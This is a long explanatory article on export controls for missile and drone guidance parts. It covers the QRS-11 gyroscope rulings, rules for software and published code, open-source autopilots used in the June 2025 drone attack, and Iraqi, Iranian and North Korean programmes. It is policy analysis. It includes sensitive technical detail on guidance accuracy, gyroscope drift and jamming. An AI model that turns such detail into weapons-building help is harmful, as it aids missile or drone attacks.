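The State official who spoke to The Washington Times conceded that China might be able to "harvest" the chips, but cited a Pentagon finding that removal would fail 70% of the time and ruin the chip. If that rate applied to each chip separately, an instrument with three chips would yield about one working sensor, and the 19 aircraft sent to China would yield about 17 in total. Seventeen sensors would be very few for a missile programme, but they might be enough for engineers who wanted to study the design, and who could also learn something from the damaged chips.

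Boeing's executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier options than buying a $60 million jet and dismantling its instruments. More than 80% of the chips were in civil use anyway, according to the figure Gibson Dunn cites. The argument is convincing for airliners but weaker for spare instruments, which a buyer could open without grounding an aircraft. Wide civil use could also worry the Pentagon, since it meant there were more places to take a chip from.

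### The 2004 remedy

The State Department changed its rules on 7 January 2004, over the Pentagon's objections. Its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2004) released quartz rate sensors, such as the QRS-11, from the munitions list under certain conditions. The sensor had to be an integral part of a commercial standby instrument for civil aircraft, or be exported solely for installation in one. It also had to matter for the aircraft's safe operation. Officials would consider whether someone could extract the sensor undamaged and put it to significant military use, and whether the diversion of even a few would be a threat. The exporter needed written confirmation in each case.

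On 9 February the State Department confirmed that two versions of the QRS-11 qualified, and the Commerce Department took over jurisdiction the same day. The State Department official described the released type as less advanced than the type in more modern American missiles. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004), the controls on these sensors depended on how they left the country.

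| What the exporter ships | Department in charge | Where it needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Loose chip, for any other use | State | Munitions rules apply |
| Loose chip, solely for installation in a foreign-made standby instrument | Commerce | Everywhere except Canada |
| Standby instrument containing the chip, or an airliner with that instrument | Commerce | Only countries under anti-terrorism controls |
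| Know-how for developing or producing the chip | State | Munitions rules apply |

The same chip could therefore be a munitions item when shipped on its own and an ordinary aircraft part once installed. The second row is the hardest to police because nobody can tell from a loose chip whether the buyer will put it in a cockpit instrument. That is a good reason for Commerce to have kept a licence requirement there.

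The remedy also tightened the de minimis rule, under which Commerce normally frees a foreign-made product from US controls if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value. The bureau set the permitted share at zero for foreign-made instruments containing these chips and for foreign-made aircraft carrying the instruments. An Airbus with three QRS-11s in its standby instrument thus stayed under US export rules however little American content it had. Its maker did not need a licence for the chips when selling it to China, but anyone sending it to a country under anti-terrorism controls needed US permission first.

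Boeing benefited from the transfer of jurisdiction to Commerce because Commerce judged the finished aircraft largely as an airliner. The de minimis rule did not help Boeing, since it covers only foreign-made products and Commerce's rules apply to American goods wherever they are.

The exemption was soon too narrow, because by 2007 some primary flight instruments also contained the chips. The State Department acknowledged this in its *Amendment of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2007), which widened the exemption on 7 June. The lawyer Clif Burns pointed out on Export Law Blog that the change would have no effect until Commerce amended its own rules to match. Commerce did so five months later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007), which also added another version of the chip for use in automatic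 flight control systems.

The special treatment ended on 31 December 2016, 23 years after the original ruling. State had narrowed its list of military guidance equipment, and officials no longer believed that any of these sensors were on it. After receiving no comments on its proposal, Commerce removed every control specific to the QRS-11, including the zero share, and left exporters to classify the chip like any other part.

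### Three other ways to draw the line

Applying the ordinary de minimis rule takes only arithmetic. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, a foreign-made product is free of US controls if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to a country that the United States embargoes or lists as a supporter of terrorism. Suppose a Norwegian company makes a $50,000 survey instrument that contains $6,000 of controlled American gyroscopes. The share is 12%, so US controls would apply if the company sold the instrument to Iran, but not if it sold it to Brazil.

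The calculation measures the controlled part's share of the product's price, which is at best a rough guide to danger. A $2,000 chip is a trivial share of an airliner's price but 40% of a $5,000 drone's. This makes some sense, because a cheap product is a cheap way to get the part. But the calculation ignores how easily the part can be removed and what it can do afterwards, and the bureau doesn't apply it where those questions worry it most. Under one current exception, for certain foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China, a single controlled American integrated circuit can be enough to bring the whole machine under US rules.

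In the EU, a general note in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) extends control to an unlisted product if listed components are its "principal element" and could feasibly be removed or used for other purposes. Officials weigh the quantity and value of the components, the know-how they contain and any special circumstances, instead of applying a fixed percentage.

An airliner with three small gyroscopes in a backup instrument would easily pass this test, but a "demonstration kit" of twenty missile-grade gyroscopes on a wooden board would fail, since the board is only packaging. If a listed inertial unit accounts for a third of an inspection drone's price and can be removed by undoing four screws, two officials could reasonably disagree about whether the drone passes. The Pentagon's 70% failure rate would be useful evidence because it bears directly on whether removal is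 feasible.

The missile regime's approach is simpler and applies mainly to aviation. Notes in the MTCR Annex allow much of the listed navigation and flight control equipment to be exported as part of a crewed aircraft, or in quantities appropriate for replacement parts. An official needs to know only what the equipment is installed in and how many spares an airline plausibly uses. These notes didn't help Boeing, because State had put the QRS-11 on the separate US munitions list, and the munitions rules had no general exception for parts inside civil products.

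### When the part is everywhere

Burns noted in 2007 that falling prices were bringing quartz rate sensors into cars, for navigation and stability control. If such a sensor were on the munitions list, the see-through rule would make every car with one a munitions export. The number of licences would depend on car sales, and officials would spend time on family cars instead of missile programmes. Foreign carmakers could avoid the rule by buying their sensors elsewhere. The US government's 2016 reforms aimed partly to reduce the incentive for foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts. Officials still use the see-through approach where they fear a control would be easy to get around, as in a 2026 US provision on AI chips.

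An exemption for named installations takes less work at first, but regulators have to keep adding new ones. The QRS-11 exemption first covered standby instruments, then primary instruments and automatic flight controls, but never cars. Each extension needed action by two departments, and while one waited for the other, exporters had to treat ordinary avionics as munitions.

The de minimis rule adapts better than the principal-element test as controlled parts become cheaper, because the parts make up a smaller share of the product's value and more products fall outside the controls without any new decision. However, foreign manufacturers have to trace the American content of everything they build and recalculate its share when prices or destinations change. The principal-element test avoids that work for most goods, but it gives manufacturers less certainty, and national authorities across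 the EU may judge the same product differently.

The missile regime's exception for crewed aircraft is easy to administer, but it covers a shrinking share of the civil products that can steer themselves. A crop-spraying drone has no crew, so the exception does not apply to a listed sensor inside it, even if the same sensor could be exported freely in an airliner.

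## How are autopilot software, published code and know-how treated?

Export control lists cover software and skill as well as hardware. Calibration software attached to an email, or an engineer's skill in testing sensors, is much harder for an inspector to find than the gyroscopes inside an airliner's standby instrument. In export law, "software" means programs, and "technology" means specific information for developing, producing or using a product. The MTCR Annex counts training, skills and consulting as forms of technology, along with blueprints and algorithms. Most entries cover software or technology only if it is closely enough connected to a listed item, and most cases depend on how that connection is worded.

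### Software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item

According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, software is usually controlled if it was specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a listed item. The word "modified" makes the test much broader because, as with hardware, an adapted program counts even if it still suits other purposes. For example, any navigation textbook covers the Kalman filter that combines inertial readings with satellite fixes, but a version adapted for a listed missile's navigation system falls under entry 9.D.4.

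Suppose a guidance set for a large missile lands half its payloads within 12 kilometres of a target 300 kilometres away. That is 4% of the range, so the set is not accurate enough to meet the 3.33% threshold for Category I. The maker then writes a software update that corrects the accelerometers for temperature, and the radius shrinks to 9 kilometres, or 3%, with no change to the hardware. The MTCR entry for guidance software, 2.D.3, includes software specially designed or modified to bring a guidance set up to Category I accuracy. The update is therefore a Category I item in its own right, with the same presumption of denial as Category I hardware.

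A maker that has legally exported a set needs no new approval to supply a bug fix for it, provided that the fix doesn't otherwise improve performance. An official who doubts that an update only fixes bugs would have to test the set before and after installing it.

The US list works in a similar way but goes further on source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit. In the eCFR version of *The Commerce Control List*, entry 7D003.a covers software specially designed or modified to reduce a system's navigational error to the controlled level. Entry 7D002 covers source code for operating any inertial navigation equipment, including equipment that is not on the list, probably because a buyer could adapt the code for better equipment.

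Entry 7D002 also covers source code for most attitude and heading reference systems, which calculate the direction a vehicle is pointing. Every drone autopilot contains code that does this. Read literally, the entry could cover a hobby autopilot's source code if its author kept it private.

### Know-how "required" for the controlled performance

The test for technology is narrower. According to SIPRI, controls apply only to information "required" for "achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of the listed item. Information that is merely useful for building the item is not controlled.

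US entry 7E004.b.7, for example, concerns fly-by-wire systems, in which a computer turns the pilot's commands into electrical signals to the control surfaces. The entry covers the technology required to work out what such a system must be able to do, but only if the system corrects the aircraft's stability at least 40 times a second and meets one of four further conditions. One is that the airframe is so unstable that the aircraft would be lost if it were not corrected within half a second.

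Suppose a company is designing a jet that becomes unrecoverable after 0.3 seconds without correction, and a computer that corrects it 80 times a second. The entry covers the company's analysis of how quickly and how far the control surfaces must move, because the jet couldn't fly without that analysis. It exempts common computing functions that have no specific role in flight control, so it doesn't cover the company's notes on loading programs and scheduling the computer's tasks. The analysis would stay controlled even if the company reused it on a more stable aircraft. Under the US list's general note on technology, know-how required for a controlled product stays controlled even when it also applies to a lesser one.

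Under these two tests, an exporter has to judge what a program is for, or which pages of a design file account for the performance, because neither test sets a number that a laboratory could check.

### Why published information is exempt

Neither test matters once the information is public. The MTCR Annex treats software and technology as "in the public domain" if people can pass them on without restriction, and copyright doesn't count as a restriction. It also exempts basic scientific research. Global Affairs Canada also exempts the minimum information needed for a patent application. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes published software and technology from the Commerce Department's rules. Publication includes release through open libraries and conferences or on a public website.

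There are three main reasons for the public-domain exclusion:

- **Free speech.** In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about posting encryption programs online, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.
- **Science.** Researchers need to publish and to check one another's work. A Reagan administration directive of 1985 kept the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.
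- **Futility.** A licence requirement for something that anyone can download would burden law-abiding exporters and hardly anyone else.

The futility argument is strong for code that is already public, but it doesn't show whether people should be free to publish the code in the first place. The free-speech argument is relevant to that decision, though its strength depends on each country's constitution. The regimes allow for such differences. Under a list from the Australian Government (2010), intangible technology should be controlled only "as far as the scope of legislation will allow".

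Governments have also made exceptions to the exclusion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), public encryption source code is exempt from US controls only if it meets additional requirements. The US also controls published files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer. As written, the MTCR's software exemption is narrower than the American one, because a note limits it to "general purpose, mass market" software. A program written for one type of missile therefore seems to stay on the regime's list even if its author posts it online.

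### The autopilot that anyone could download

Amateur drone builders relied on the public-domain exclusion. Anderson (2008), the founder of the hobby website DIY Drones, asked why nobody had arrested him and his fellow members for publishing autopilot code, schematics and circuit-board designs when nearly half of the site's users were outside the United States. He believed that autopilots were on the US munitions list, whose controls also cover electronic transfers. His answer was that export controls no longer applied because the group released everything to the public.

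A reader later objected that a civil drone belongs on the Commerce Department's list, which then covered drones capable of autonomous flight. The reader accepted that an assembled drone was controlled, and worried about a seller who shipped an airframe, a motor and an autopilot abroad and let the buyer download the software. The reader thought the intended end use would be obvious in that case, and asked whether Anderson had requested a ruling from the Commerce Department.

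Anderson was probably wrong about the list but right about the code, because both departments exempt public information. His argument would have been weaker under the munitions rules, since the State Department has at times insisted that people get its approval before publishing munitions data. The reader was right about the hardware, because publishing a circuit diagram doesn't exempt the circuit board.

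ArduPilot came out of DIY Drones, and volunteers and companies extended it from model aeroplanes to helicopters, boats and submarines. Its developers say more than a million vehicles have used it. The other leading open-source autopilot, PX4, began as a student project at ETH Zurich in Switzerland.

Lockheed Martin kept the code for its Kestrel autopilot private and asked the US government for a commodity jurisdiction ruling, which decides whether an item is on the munitions list. In 2014 it announced that the Kestrel 3.0 and a version of its Indago four-rotor drone had moved to the Commerce Department's export rules. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, a trade magazine, said the change allowed "quick, affordable deployments for international markets". The Kestrel could hold a drone steady, cross-check its sensors and bring it home if the radio link failed. Users of open-source autopilots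 had much the same functions without needing a ruling.

| What goes abroad | US treatment |
|---|---|
| Autopilot source code on a public website | Outside the Commerce Department's rules |
| A circuit board running that code | Commerce rules apply, and many boards need no licence |
| The Kestrel 3.0 | Munitions rules before the ruling, Commerce rules after it |
| A private version of the open code, adapted for a listed missile | Controlled, because the adapted version isn't public |

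The last row matters because open-source licences allow private changes. PX4's licence lets a company keep its improvements secret. ArduPilot's licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to give the recipient the source code, but does not require them to publish it. ArduPilot's developers have pledged not to knowingly help turn vehicles into weapons, but the licence does not let them stop others from doing so.

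### From hobby code to military drones

The US military became a user too. Congress had barred it from buying Chinese drones, and officials turned to open-source software to help replace them, according to Auterion, a company that sells drone software based on PX4. The government chose PX4 and MAVLink, a common format for messages between a drone and its ground station, for its Blue sUAS programme of approved small drones. Auterion had a contract to supply the software, which gave it a reason to promote the choice. It also acknowledges that manufacturers could still add proprietary programs. Even so, the choice suggests that the open code was good enough for short-range reconnaissance.

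Ukrainian forces have used open-source autopilots widely since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The best-known case is the attack of 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones, by its own count, from lorries parked near Russian airfields. Video from the drones showed ArduPilot's display, and Anderson publicly recognised the software. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but analysts using satellite images confirmed far fewer losses. According to Ukrainian accounts, operators controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks. Delays on such a link make precise flying difficult, so an autopilot that can keep the drone level and in place by itself helps a lot.

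### Did publication defeat the controls?

Flight software that keeps a drone stable and flies it through waypoints once required a skilled team or an expensive purchase. ArduPilot and PX4, which other users have tested for years, removed that one obstacle by making such software free to download, and no licensing officer learns who downloads it.

But the controls probably would not have worked even without the exclusion. The missile regime's main autopilot entries cover vehicles with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and hobby drones had far shorter ranges. An American ban on publishing also would not have stopped students in Zurich from writing PX4.

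The open code also didn't replace good sensors. The gyroscope in the phone-grade sensors described earlier drifts by 20 degrees per hour. If a drone with this gyroscope loses its satellite fixes to jamming in level flight, the drift alone causes a position error of about 34 metres after one minute and about 4.3 kilometres after five, by the formula *g*ω*t*³/6. Accelerometer errors add to this. Software can estimate and subtract a steady error while the fixes last, but it can't predict how a cheap sensor's error will change afterwards.

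An operator can get round jamming with a human pilot watching a video link, as in the June 2025 attack, or with software that compares camera images with a map. Camera navigation is more worrying for export control because it replaces a controlled sensor with a cheap camera and more code. Other ways of resisting jamming rely mostly on hardware, in the form of special antennas and receivers.

The builder also has to make everything work together. An open autopilot has hundreds of settings, and the right values depend on the airframe, the motors and the load. The builder has to find them through test flights, and a bad choice can cause a crash. Ukraine took about a year and a half to prepare the June 2025 attack, and much of the difficulty lay in getting the drones to the airfields unnoticed. ArduPilot is designed for aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, so a team building a ballistic missile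 would still need its own guidance software, much better sensors and a way to test them.

The exclusion therefore did little to weaken the missile controls. It matters more for small attack drones, because stable flight between waypoints is a large part of what an attacker needs when the target is a parked bomber a few kilometres away. Governments can't withdraw the code now that so many people have copies, and the same problem arises with open-weight AI models.

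### Transfers without a shipment

Private software and know-how remain subject to export controls, but governments struggle to detect transfers. An engineer can email a design file in seconds and keep the original, so there is no customs declaration or missing stock to reveal the transfer, as there would be with a gyroscope. A download from a company server looks like any other network traffic. SIPRI points out that the authorities have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

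Teaching leaves even less evidence. Under US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2001), training a customer's engineers counted as an export as soon as they received the technology, wherever the course took place. An investigator who suspects an unlicensed course may find an attendance list and slides, but neither would show how the instructor answered questions.

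## Did the controls hold back missile guidance programmes?

Export controls on guidance technology can do some good without stopping a missile programme, since they may delay it, make it more expensive or leave its missiles less accurate. But crediting the controls with any of these effects requires estimating what the country would have built without them, which nobody can observe. A government that cancels a missile after suppliers refuse to sell it gyroscopes may also have run out of money, lost a partner or accepted an American offer. Accuracy is also hard to judge, because most published figures are design goals or sales claims rather than results from tests or combat.

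### Condor II

In 1984 Argentina, Egypt and Iraq agreed to build a two-stage solid-fuel missile with a range of up to 750 kilometres. The Argentines called it the Condor II and the Iraqis the Badr-2000. Egypt and Iraq supplied most of the money, and much of the technology came illegally from Western Europe, according to *Argentina*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists. In 1993, the year the Argentine programme ended, the Los Angeles Times reported that the missile had never flown.

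Defenders of the MTCR often cite this case, and the timing supports them. France, Italy and West Germany, whose companies had been supplying the project, helped found the regime in 1987. By 1989 deliveries were so late that Iraq ended the agreement, according to the Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraq itself acknowledged that export restrictions had significantly affected its missile work in the late 1980s, and the joint two-stage missile was among the projects that suffered, according to the UN inspectors' report *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (UNMOVIC, 2005).

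Money and diplomacy mattered as well. NTI lists both the MTCR and the breakdown of the funding arrangement as reasons that cash and expertise stopped reaching Argentina. The United States transferred computer and nuclear technology to Argentina in exchange for ending the programme. The controls probably delayed the missile long enough for its backers to lose patience, and the American offer then gave Argentina a reason to stop.

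The controls came too late to stop Iraq from receiving missile designs and two large mixers for solid fuel. UN inspectors wrecked the mixers in 1992, but former Iraqi officials said engineers repaired one of them ten years later. These accounts of Condor II's collapse don't single out guidance equipment, so the case is better evidence about missile controls in general than about controls on gyroscopes.

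### Iraq's own missiles

Iraq's other long-range missiles began with purchases that the MTCR did not prevent. The Soviet Union delivered 819 Scud-B missiles between 1974 and 1988. They could not reach Tehran, so in 1987 Iraqi engineers produced the Al Husayn, a version with a lighter payload and a range of 650 kilometres. Its guidance was crude, but better gyroscopes would not have stopped it from breaking up on re-entry, which NTI notes it often did.

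After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraqi ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and kept Iraq under an arms embargo. Iraq went on building missiles that were nominally within the limit, but its engineers had to make do with the guidance parts they could get. The Al Samud II, a liquid-fuel missile, used gyroscopes from cruise missiles. Until November 2002, a timer shut off its engine after a fixed time, whatever speed the missile had reached. This made the missile inaccurate, because one that is only 1% too fast at cut-off overshoots a target 150 kilometres away by about 3 kilometres. Iraqi engineers then replaced the timer with an accelerometer that measured the speed.

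The solid-fuel Al Fat'h is the clearest case of a missile that was less accurate because its makers couldn't get guidance equipment. Iraq wanted half of the guided missiles to land within 150 metres of the target, and half of the unguided ones within 750 metres. In flight tests, the unguided version did not meet even the 750-metre goal. Iraq tried a sample inertial system from Yugoslavia and judged it inadequate. One source told the American investigators that Belarus had delivered 50 guidance sets, but the investigators could not confirm this. The Iraqi army accepted unguided missiles in the meantime, and the designers partly made up for the poor accuracy with a warhead that scattered hundreds of bomblets. An official in the missile programme said Iraq was within weeks of being able to fly a fully guided version when the war began in March 2003.

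The MTCR's gyroscope limit probably had little to do with this. Iraq specified a drift rate of 1 degree per hour for the Al Fat'h, and the regime's drift entry covers only gyroscopes that are stable to under half a degree per hour. A short-range missile doesn't need very good gyroscopes. By the formula for level flight, a drift of 1 degree per hour causes an error of less than 50 metres in three minutes, roughly the time such a missile is in the air. Iraq was held back mainly by the UN embargo, which did not depend on a drift threshold, and the inspections that backed it up. Guidance was also not the only cause of the misses. A senior Iraqi official blamed the steel, which was hard to form into straight motor cases. Iraq could not get the preferred alloy in large enough sheets.

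### The gyroscopes in the Tigris

Iraq did once obtain much better gyroscopes. *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (Orlov and Potter, 1998) reconstructs how a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman, Wi'am Gharbiya, bought them in 1995 from a plant near Moscow that was dismantling submarine-launched nuclear missiles. He promised to pay $120,000 for guidance parts for 80 missiles, or $1,500 per missile. The parts, described on customs forms as "micromotors", left Moscow's Sheremetyevo Airport without difficulty on scheduled Royal Jordanian flights.

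In August 1995 the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who ran Iraq's weapons programmes defected. A week later an Iraqi missile official had at least some of the guidance parts thrown into the Tigris. In November Jordan seized others on their way to Baghdad, and in December divers directed by UN inspectors searched the river.

| | Gyroscopes | Accelerometers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached Jordan | 240 | 240 |
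| Seized in Jordan | 120 | 120 |
| Recovered from the Tigris | 33 | 26 |
| Unaccounted for | 87 | 94 |

The missing parts would be enough for about 30 guidance systems. Russia had rules that should have stopped the export, but its prosecutors closed the case in 1998 without charging anyone. They treated the parts as scrap metal. The dismantling plant had legally sold them to another Russian company, and a new criminal code no longer explicitly penalised exporting missile components. Orlov and Potter argue that the prosecutors could still have charged the sellers over the false customs declaration if the authorities had wanted them to.

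The gyroscope deal was a serious failure of export control, but it probably did little to improve Iraq's missiles. The gyroscopes came from missiles that could fly more than 4,000 miles. According to one account in *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq* (Orlov, 1998), Gharbiya's Iraqi patron complained that they were far too advanced for Scuds. Iraqi engineers would also have needed documentation, technical support and a platform to mount them on. UNMOVIC found no evidence that anything Iraq sought between 1991 and 1995 was used in a banned weapon.

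The controls made Iraqi procurement more expensive. From the late 1980s Iraq bought through chains of brokers, using false end-user certificates and bank accounts in several countries, and the inspectors concluded that this significantly raised the final price. Iraq also moved much of its buying to countries without a working licensing system.

### Countries that kept going

India faced restrictions on missile technology for decades and developed its own. NTI's *India Missile Overview* says that India had to invest in this work because it was outside the MTCR until 2016, and that export controls can now do almost nothing to disrupt its missile industry in the long run. *Guidance & Navigation*, from India's defence research agency DRDO, lists laser gyroscopes, chip-sized sensors and an aircraft navigation system accurate to one nautical mile per hour. That is a drift of about 0.017 degrees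 per hour, roughly one-thirtieth of the limit on the missile list.

The restrictions delayed India's rocket programme. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) counts impeding India's long-range rockets during the 1990s among the regime's successes. But the restrictions also gave Indian laboratories a customer that could not easily buy guidance equipment abroad. India might have built a guidance industry anyway, for prestige or to avoid depending on foreigners. Even so, the restrictions may well have led India to make better gyroscopes in the long term, which is the opposite of what the suppliers wanted.

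North Korea's aims made controls on precision less useful. According to a history of the negotiations that CSIS quotes, the control regime's founders wanted to cover missiles that could land within 10 kilometres of the target, because a larger miss would significantly reduce the damage a 20-kiloton bomb could do to a spread-out city. A country with nuclear warheads can therefore threaten nearby cities with fairly poor guidance. Landing within 10 kilometres is much harder at a range of 8,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from North Korea to the western United States, because the allowed error is only about an eighth of one per cent of the range. North Korea has tested most of its longest-range missiles on steep paths that end close to home, so their accuracy at full range is uncertain.

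It is also unclear how much of North Korea's missile technology is its own. Analysts long believed that its engineers had developed their missiles from Scuds acquired through Egypt around 1980. In 2010, North Korea displayed a missile apparently based on a Soviet submarine-launched one. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* describes a later analysis, which concluded that the country had relied on Russian supplies for its Scuds and medium-range missiles too. If so, the controls failed in the supplier's country, as they did with Gharbiya's gyroscopes.

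Russia has fired North Korea's shorter-range missiles at Ukraine, which provides some evidence of their accuracy. Ukrainian officials said that early ones missed by one to three kilometres, and that by the beginning of 2025 the error had fallen to between 50 and 100 metres. Better parts, Russian help or practice could each explain the improvement.

Engineers developed Iran's best-known precision missiles, the Fateh-110 family, by adding inertial guidance and movable fins to an unguided rocket. In January 2020 Iranian ballistic missiles hit individual buildings at Al Asad, an air base in Iraq used by American troops. Results at longer range have been worse. After Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, analysts at the James Martin Center, an American research institute, studied where missiles had landed at the Nevatim air base. They estimated that the missiles typically missed by about 1.2 kilometres,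 assuming Iran was aiming at the aircraft hangars. Jamming or a different aim point could account for part of that distance.

Iran kept importing parts while it learned to make its own. Karp cites American diplomatic cables alleging that Chinese-made graphite exhaust vanes were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert, argued that Iranian industry was already too advanced for export controls to stop. On that view, imported parts speed up the programme, but its success doesn't depend on them. Other analysts thought Iran still depended on foreign technology.

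### What satellite navigation changed

GPS let missile designers avoid the most expensive inertial sensors. Anyone with a receiver can use the civil signal for free. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded it, and positions could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, though users could remove much of the deliberate error by comparing readings with a second receiver at a known location. Afterwards errors of around 10 metres became normal even without this correction.

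Even the degraded signal was far more accurate than the 10 kilometres that worried the regime's founders, so a country that wanted to hit a city with a nuclear weapon gained little from the change in 2000. The change mattered for conventional warheads, most of which have to land within tens of metres of a building to destroy it.

The 300-kilometre missile from the earlier examples would miss its target by hundreds of metres with accelerometers at the missile list's limits. A good satellite receiver can measure speed to within roughly 0.1 metres per second, which would reduce that error to about 35 metres. The designer could then use accelerometers that are much too poor to be on the list.

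A ballistic missile can't always take advantage of this. When its engine cuts off, it is flying too fast for an aircraft receiver that isn't subject to export controls. Position fixes are of little use after that unless the missile has fins or small thrusters to correct its path. Wind and an uneven engine shutdown cause further errors that a receiver can measure but not remove.

Cruise missiles and long-range drones gain the most from satellite navigation. They fly slowly enough to use an ordinary receiver and can correct their course all the way to the target. Only three states had cruise missiles in 1987, but 23 states and one armed group had them in 2021 (Alberque and Wright, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, 2021). Satellite navigation contributed to this increase by removing one of the hardest parts of the design, but small jet engines also spread and armed forces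 came to value these weapons more.

Jamming restores some of the value of good gyroscopes. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out, and the missile then has to rely on its inertial sensors. How much good gyroscopes help depends on how long the jamming lasts. The table gives the position error from gyroscope drift alone in level flight, starting from the last good fix.

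| Time without fixes | Phone-grade gyroscope, 20 degrees per hour | Gyroscope at the missile list's limit, 0.5 degrees per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 1 metre | A few centimetres |
| 1 minute | About 34 metres | Under 1 metre |
| 5 minutes | About 4.3 kilometres | About 110 metres |

A single satellite-navigation jammer beside the target may affect only the last few seconds of a missile's flight, when even a phone-grade gyroscope is good enough. If the defender can jam signals for a hundred kilometres around the target, the attacker needs better sensors. Controls on good gyroscopes therefore still have some effect, but mainly against countries whose enemies can jam over a wide area, and only until those countries find another way to determine a missile's position, such as cameras.

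### A lasting success or a delay?

Most scholars who have assessed the regime credit it with slowing missile programmes but disagree about how much the delay matters. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, concludes that it may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but can't ultimately prevent their development. Mistry's book *Containing Missile Proliferation* records that several regional powers failed to advance their missile plans in the regime's first decade, but that North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel later tested medium-range missiles.

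The best argument that the regime worked is the number of countries that gave up their missile ambitions. Roughly a dozen were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and by 2012 Karp counted only four candidates. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Taiwan and Libya all abandoned missile programmes or rockets that could have become missiles. Spector points out that the regime's founders had no earlier treaty or accepted norm against missiles to build on. The regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for whenever a new government or a change in regional security created an opening. The Security Council later used the MTCR's list to define what nobody may sell to North Korea, a much stricter rule than the regime's own.

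This is a strong argument for the regime, but a weaker one for controls on parts. Karp notes that several of the countries that gave up long-range missiles went on developing space rockets, so a lack of technology can't have stopped them. Some bargained for something in return, as Brazil did when it joined the regime in 1995 after winning American help with its space programme. Spector accepts that outside events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Gulf War, helped in virtually every success. A much harsher assessment from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, calls the regime's achievements against missiles for weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

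The programmes that survived offer some support for the view that the regime mostly bought time. Alberque and Wright argue that a state that wants advanced missiles and is willing to pay for them will probably succeed, and they list precision guidance among the hurdles that many more countries have now cleared. The Arms Control Association explains that the market also works against the controls, because each supplier that joins the regime leaves more of the trade to those outside it, while demand for missiles stays the same. CSIS thinks the controls worked as long as the United States and its allies had a clear technological lead. Iran and North Korea, two of the regime's main targets, now supply missile capabilities to Russia.

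These views can be reconciled, because the value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Condor II fell so far behind that its partners gave up, and Argentina then accepted a better offer. Iran and North Korea still wanted missiles at the end of the same period. Controls on guidance parts were never likely to change their minds, and by then satellite navigation had reduced the need for the best of those parts.

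## Why did guidance parts still reach Russian missiles and cheap attack drones?

Russia has fired thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of drones at Ukraine since February 2022. Many left enough wreckage for investigators to open the guidance units and read the markings on the chips. Analysts assessing Iraq's or Iran's missiles had to rely on interviews, seized shipments and estimates of accuracy. Wreckage is better evidence of which parts the builders used, though it doesn't show how hard those parts were to get.

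### What investigators found

RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the first large study, *Silicon Lifeline*, in August 2022. Its researchers examined 27 weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 different foreign components. American companies had apparently made 317 of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Byrne (2024), whose team at RUSI did the research, told a US Senate subcommittee that at least 80 of the 450, or about 18%, were subject to US export controls. Russia had evaded the controls to get those parts, but most of the others may have faced few restrictions. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) notes that many were of a kind used in microwave ovens.

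Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British group that traces diverted weapons, has since documented well over 12,000 individual parts. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with CAR, gives results for several samples.

| Weapons | Parts in the sample | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Russian missiles and drones | 3,211 | Russian companies made 36% of the missile parts and 7% of the drone parts |
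| 20 Shahed-136 drones, Iranian-made and Russian-made | Nearly 2,000, over 1,400 with an identifiable brand | All but 15 of the identifiable parts were foreign |
| One Russian Kh-69 cruise missile | 466 | Almost half Russian |
| One North Korean ballistic missile | More than 290, mostly from its navigation system | All foreign |

Very few of the Shahed's parts met the thresholds on the MTCR's list, although the drone as a whole does, because its reported range of up to 2,000 kilometres is far above the regime's 300-kilometre threshold.

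Ukraine's military intelligence service, the GUR, keeps the longest running count. LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026) reports that the agency had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems by August 2026. That month the GUR also published details of 140 parts from the Iskander-M ballistic missile. Only about a quarter were Russian, and 63 came from American manufacturers, according to UK Defence Journal. One unit, which processes flight data and is associated with the missile's laser gyroscope, had 43 identified parts, of which 5 were Russian.

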